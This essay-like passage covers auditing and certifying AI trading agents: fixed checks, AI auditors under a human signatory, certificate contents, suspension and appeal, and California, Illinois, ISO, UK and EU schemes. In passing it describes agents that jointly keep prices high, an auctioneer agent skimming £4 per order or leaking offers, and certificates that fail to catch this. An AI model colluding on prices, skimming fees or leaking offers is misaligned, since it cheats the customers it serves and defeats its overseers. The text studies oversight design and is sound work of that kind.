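A fixed program should make every check that has an exact answer. For the sawmills, it can recompute all 10,000 prices, verify the signatures on the offers and compare the number of records with the mills' own counts. Arguments or instructions written in a delivery note cannot change its calculations. It can still be wrong if it reads the same incomplete file as the auctioneer, or if its author misunderstood the rule, so someone other than the author should test it on orders with known results.

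Dong and Chen build this priority into CrossAudit, a system for supervising AI agents that do scientific research. Fixed scripts run first, and no AI model can overrule a serious failure they find. An auditor from another vendor then reads the work and must cite the written rules it applied. If a serious objection remains after three rounds, a person decides. A trial with 43 planted defects showed that two vendors' models read the same rulebook differently, but not that either was better.

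An AI auditor is most useful for judgments that a fixed program cannot make, such as whether a bargaining agent's messages misled a buyer. It should work from the original records and write down its finding before it receives the operator's explanation.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person to sign the final opinion and to have the authority to withhold it. That person should also decide what a vague word in the rule means and whether to accept a late explanation. The signer can't reread everything, but should check more than the cases the AI auditor flags, since even nine judges who agree can be wrong.

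Suppose the AI auditor flags the messages for 150 of the 10,000 orders. The signatory could read those and a random 300 of the rest. Finding no breach in the random sample would put the breach rate among the unflagged orders below about 1%, provided the signatory would have recognised a breach. At five minutes an order, reading all 450 would take 37.5 hours.

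## Issuing, publishing and withdrawing the assurance

Once the signatory accepts the findings, the scheme has to publish them in a form that strangers can use. Most people who deal with an agent will never read the full audit report, so the certificate itself needs enough detail for them to decide how far to trust it. The sawmills' auctioneer might earn one like this:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2026, auctioneer version 4.2 (fingerprint 7c1e…90b4) followed its published rule of 15 December 2025, "the lower offer wins at the higher offer's price", in every order we inspected. We inspected 300 of the 10,000 completed orders, drawn at random after they closed, and also the 40 largest. In a separate test, we caught 40 of 50 planted breaches and raised no false alarms. We did not see staff phone calls or the 140 orders that buyers cancelled. The mills appointed us. Our fixed fee of £20,000 came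 from a levy on orders. This certificate expires on 31 December 2026, or as soon as the operator changes the agent.

A customer can work out from this that the agent probably broke the rule on fewer than about 1.25% of orders, allowing for the one breach in five that the auditor misses. The next certificate gives a customer almost nothing to work with:

> AuctionBot has passed an independent audit of its fairness, security and reliability. Our experts reviewed thousands of transactions and found no material problems. AuctionBot was certified in 2026.

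The assurance doesn't specify a rule or version, and the operator may have picked the transactions. An auditor could sign it in good faith even if the auctioneer kept its £4 per order, because £4 is less than 5% of an £85 price and the auditor might consider that immaterial.

The certificate's payment line should include help in kind. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A certificate that stated only "no fee" would have left out both the credits and the connection between the models.

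The expiry date should depend on how often the agent or its surroundings change. If there is a 5% chance each month of an important change that nobody reports, the certificate has a 74% chance of still describing the agent after six months and a 54% chance after a year.

### Checking a certificate during a deal

A buyer's agent can check the auctioneer's certificate before it places an order:

1. It takes the auditor's public key from the scheme's register and checks the signature on the certificate. It should not accept a key from the auctioneer, which could supply a forged certificate and a matching key together.
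2. It confirms that the certificate covers this kind of order and has not expired.
3. It asks the auctioneer for a fresh attestation and compares the fingerprint with the one on the certificate.
4. It looks up whether the scheme has suspended or withdrawn the certificate.

The buyer can also set its own conditions, such as refusing any agent whose operator chose the auditor. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a central directory that ties each agent's cryptographic identity to its legal owner. The buyer could also use this directory to find out whom to sue.

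Status information has to be recent. Suppose an auctioneer handles 500 orders a day and takes £4 from each. If buyers' agents check its status once a day, the auctioneer can take up to £2,000 after the scheme suspends it. With hourly checks, the maximum falls to about £83.

Looking up each certificate would also show the register's operator who is dealing with whom, which rivals may want to keep secret. The auctioneer can avoid this by fetching a signed, time-stamped status note from the register every hour and showing it to each buyer. If the note is missing or old, the buyer's agent should treat the auctioneer as uncertified, or at least limit the size of the order.

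### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Suppose each of the two phone-case websites runs an agent that starts at £10 and then copies its rival's last price. An auditor tests each agent against a rival that always charges £8. After the first hour the agent charges £8 too, so it passes. But when the two agents compete with each other in the real market, both start at £10 and stay there.

Prices can also keep rising when two agents respond to each other. One agent might charge 1% less than its rival, and the other 5% more because its seller has better reviews. Each behaves sensibly against a rival with a fixed price, but together they raise the price by about 4% every round, so it doubles in 18 rounds. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the properties of individual agents may not be enough to predict harmful behaviour in a group.

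An agent's results can depend on the market's rules as well as its participants. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, when the market paid its information monitor for new evidence, people whose agents ran on Claude Sonnet earned $12.50 more per episode than people whose agents ran on the weaker Haiku. When the market paid for each report instead, the gap fell to $2.90, too small to distinguish from zero. They ran only six simulated worlds with Claude agents, so the exact figures mean little. But they sensibly recommend that anyone who publishes an agent's results describe the market, its participants and any base models they share, and a certificate should include the same information.

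An auditor cannot test every combination of agents. Twenty agents can form 210 pairs, counting pairs of copies of the same agent, and 15,504 groups of five different agents. The auditor can test the most likely groups before launch, and the marketplace can then monitor actual prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers, which might raise transaction costs or limit an agent's requests when trading looks abnormal. In an emergency, they could pause the whole market.

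If each agent followed its own rule, the scheme has no obvious certificate to withdraw. It could prepare for this by certifying an agent only for certain markets, such as those where no more than half the sellers use the same pricing software.

### When to audit again

A full audit after every update would be too expensive, so the scheme should announce which changes require what.

| Change | What the auditor should do |
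|---|---|
| New model | Repeat the whole conduct audit |
| New tool or data feed | Retest every rule that the tool could affect |
| New standing instructions | Rerun saved deals, and repeat the audit if the results differ in any way that matters |
| New mix of rivals, or new market rules | Repeat the group tests |
| Spelling correction | Confirm the change, rerun a few saved deals and certify the new fingerprint |

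Comparing fingerprints reveals a change to the certified agent's program or model, but not a new mix of rivals, because the agent stays the same. The marketplace therefore has to notify the scheme's operators when, for example, sellers with a quarter of the trade have switched agents, or when most sellers have moved to one base model.

### Suspension, appeal and notice

Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that wrongly certified agents create a need for monitoring, liability and suspension, while wrongly rejected agents need a way to appeal and reapply.

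Whether to suspend an agent before hearing from its operator depends on the cost of wrongly suspending it and the cost of wrongly leaving it running. Suppose an investigation takes two weeks, and a suspension for that long would cost an honest auctioneer £20,000. If the auctioneer is accused of taking £4 per order, and the accusation is true, waiting would cost the parties about £3,100. Suspension is then worthwhile only if the accusation is at least 87% likely to be true. If the auctioneer is instead accused of leaking offers, and two more weeks of leaks would cost £60,000, a probability of 25% is enough. In the first case, the scheme could mark the certificate "under review" and hold back the disputed money instead of suspending the agent.

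Tomašev and colleagues favour a faster response to agents that breach trust, in which a market could automatically revoke an agent's credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its past transactions for investigation. This speed is useful when an agent could empty an account in minutes, but a false alarm would do a lot of damage before anyone could appeal. The operator should receive the evidence against it, without its rivals' secrets, and examiners who had no part in the original finding should hear the appeal.

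A withdrawal notice should give the date from which the certificate was no longer reliable, which may be long before the auditor found the problem. If the auctioneer started taking the £4 on 1 March and the auditor discovered it on 10 May, the breach affected about 3,900 orders and £15,500. The scheme should contact everyone who had an order in that period, including former customers who no longer check the register. It should tell each mill which of its orders were affected and how much it is owed, but not what the other mill offered.

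### The schemes that exist

California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits from January 2029. The auditor must give the audited company a signed report that covers the scope, the results, anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. This is close to the good certificate above, but the law does not require the report to include an expiry date or the source of the auditor's fee, or require the auditor to share it with the company's customers or rivals.

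Before removing an auditor from the register, the state must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law has no similar process for withdrawing a favourable report on an AI system, and it does not settle what happens to reports that a removed auditor has already signed.

SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations, though nobody has to hire one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the audited company may pay these organisations, but not on terms that depend on the result. The state must draw up procedures for suspending them, and has to consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

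Earlier drafts of SB 813 were much closer to a true certification scheme. Private bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In one draft a certificate was a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and in a later one it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

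An executive order has since moved the main deadlines into 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In November a panel of experts recommended going further, though none of its recommendations is law yet. They include mandatory independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants the state to license verification organisations and to consider assigning them to companies.

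A new Illinois law requires large developers of frontier models to hire independent auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the audits are meant to show that a developer's risk processes work as intended.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage AI. Neither standard directly covers an agent's conduct, so a company could have excellent procedures and still run a pricing agent that has learned to keep prices high.

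The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance is a plan to build a profession, and it does not certify any agent. Planned measures include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, guidance on the information auditors need from companies, and an £11 million innovation fund.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act, such as assessing and reducing the risks it poses to society. A separate law, the Digital Markets Act, deals with platforms that rank their own products above their rivals'.

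IViR's *Trust and Power in Platform Auditing* raises the questions of how consistent the auditors' conclusions are and what role business interests play. A better test than comparing overall opinions would have two auditors examine the same platform separately and compare their conclusions duty by duty. Overall opinions would not settle these questions, because a negative conclusion about one duty makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 30 duties and the chances of clearing each one are independent. The platform would avoid a negative opinion 21% of the time with a strict auditor who has a 95% chance of clearing each duty, and 74% of the time with an auditor who has a 99% chance.

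| Scheme | What it covers | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|
| California | A company's controls for obeying state law | Only where a state law concerns it |
| Illinois | A large developer's risk processes | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | No |
| UK roadmap | The skills, ethics and access of auditors | No |
| Digital Services Act | A platform's duties under the act | Not directly |

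California comes closest. An audit there might cover the controls that keep a landlord's software within the state's 2025 rent-setting law, but it would not examine whether rents were competitive. The sawmills would have to write their own scheme into their contract with the auctioneer. They could copy AB 1405's requirement to list gaps in the evidence, and add the details about payment and expiry that the bill leaves out.

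### A certificate as a ticket to market

Operators have more reason to seek a certificate if they cannot trade without one. Zhang and Xu model a customer who wants an AI agent to use their account on a platform such as a shopping site. If the platform can block any agent, the agent's developer will invest too little in making it work there, because the platform could later demand a large share of the profit. If customers can bring any agent they like, the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and its other users. Under a compromise between these two rules, the platform may refuse an uncertified agent but must not turn away a certified one merely because it is automated.

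Zhang and Xu compare the arrangements in a simulation, in which the welfare loss is the shortfall from the best possible outcome.

| Who gets access | Developer's investment | Output | Expected cost of harm | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents the platform allows | 1.01 | 9.46 | 0.043 | 19.5% |
| Any agent a customer chooses | 1.08 | 9.65 | 0.041 | 17.5% |
| Certified agents | 1.96 | 11.52 | 0.020 | 9.5% |

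The simulation's inputs are illustrative, so its results are not a forecast. The model also treats spending on safety and spending on usefulness as the same investment. Certification halves the cost of harm, but that cost was already tiny, and nearly all the benefit comes from higher output. The simulation therefore supports guaranteed access more strongly than it supports safety testing.

The standard also has to be set at the right level. In the model, a developer must invest (0.15 / k − 1) / 2 to bring its agent's risk down to a limit of k. Tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.03 doubles the required investment from 1 to 2. Imprecise tests also raise it. If the certifier's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.01 and it wants 95% confidence that an agent will meet the 0.05 limit, the developer has to invest about 1.7 instead of 1. If the required investment gets too high, developers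 give up on certification and the platform regains control.

Tomašev and colleagues would likewise require AI agents to meet safety standards before entering a market, and would recertify them as tests improve. They worry that safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive, so careless ones win the business. If customers pay more for certified agents, careful developers can recover the cost of the checks.

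Certificates can also protect established firms from competition. A yearly audit that costs £30,000 adds 30p to each deal for an operator with 100,000 deals a year, but £30 for a newcomer with 1,000. A levy on each deal would spread the cost more fairly. Zhang and Xu warn that a standard can become a barrier to entry if it is expensive, opaque, or controlled by the platform without review. They recommend published standards, equal treatment, refusals based on evidence, and a right of appeal. BSA, a software trade group, argued that California's framework for verification organisations was premature, even after legislators had removed a proposed standards commission.

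Another objection is that certificates create false confidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries that companies may test models mainly to reassure the public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their work.

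AB 1405 could mislead customers. It requires auditors to display their state registration number in all their advertisements, but the notice that registration is not an endorsement appears on the state's website, so some customers will see only the number.

A certificate can leave customers worse off if they stop checking for themselves. Suppose buyers catch 40% of the auctioneer's overcharges by comparing their receipts with the mills' receipts. If they stop comparing once the auctioneer is certified, and the audit catches only 30%, more overcharges get through than before. The parties should keep making their own easy checks and report any mismatch to the scheme.
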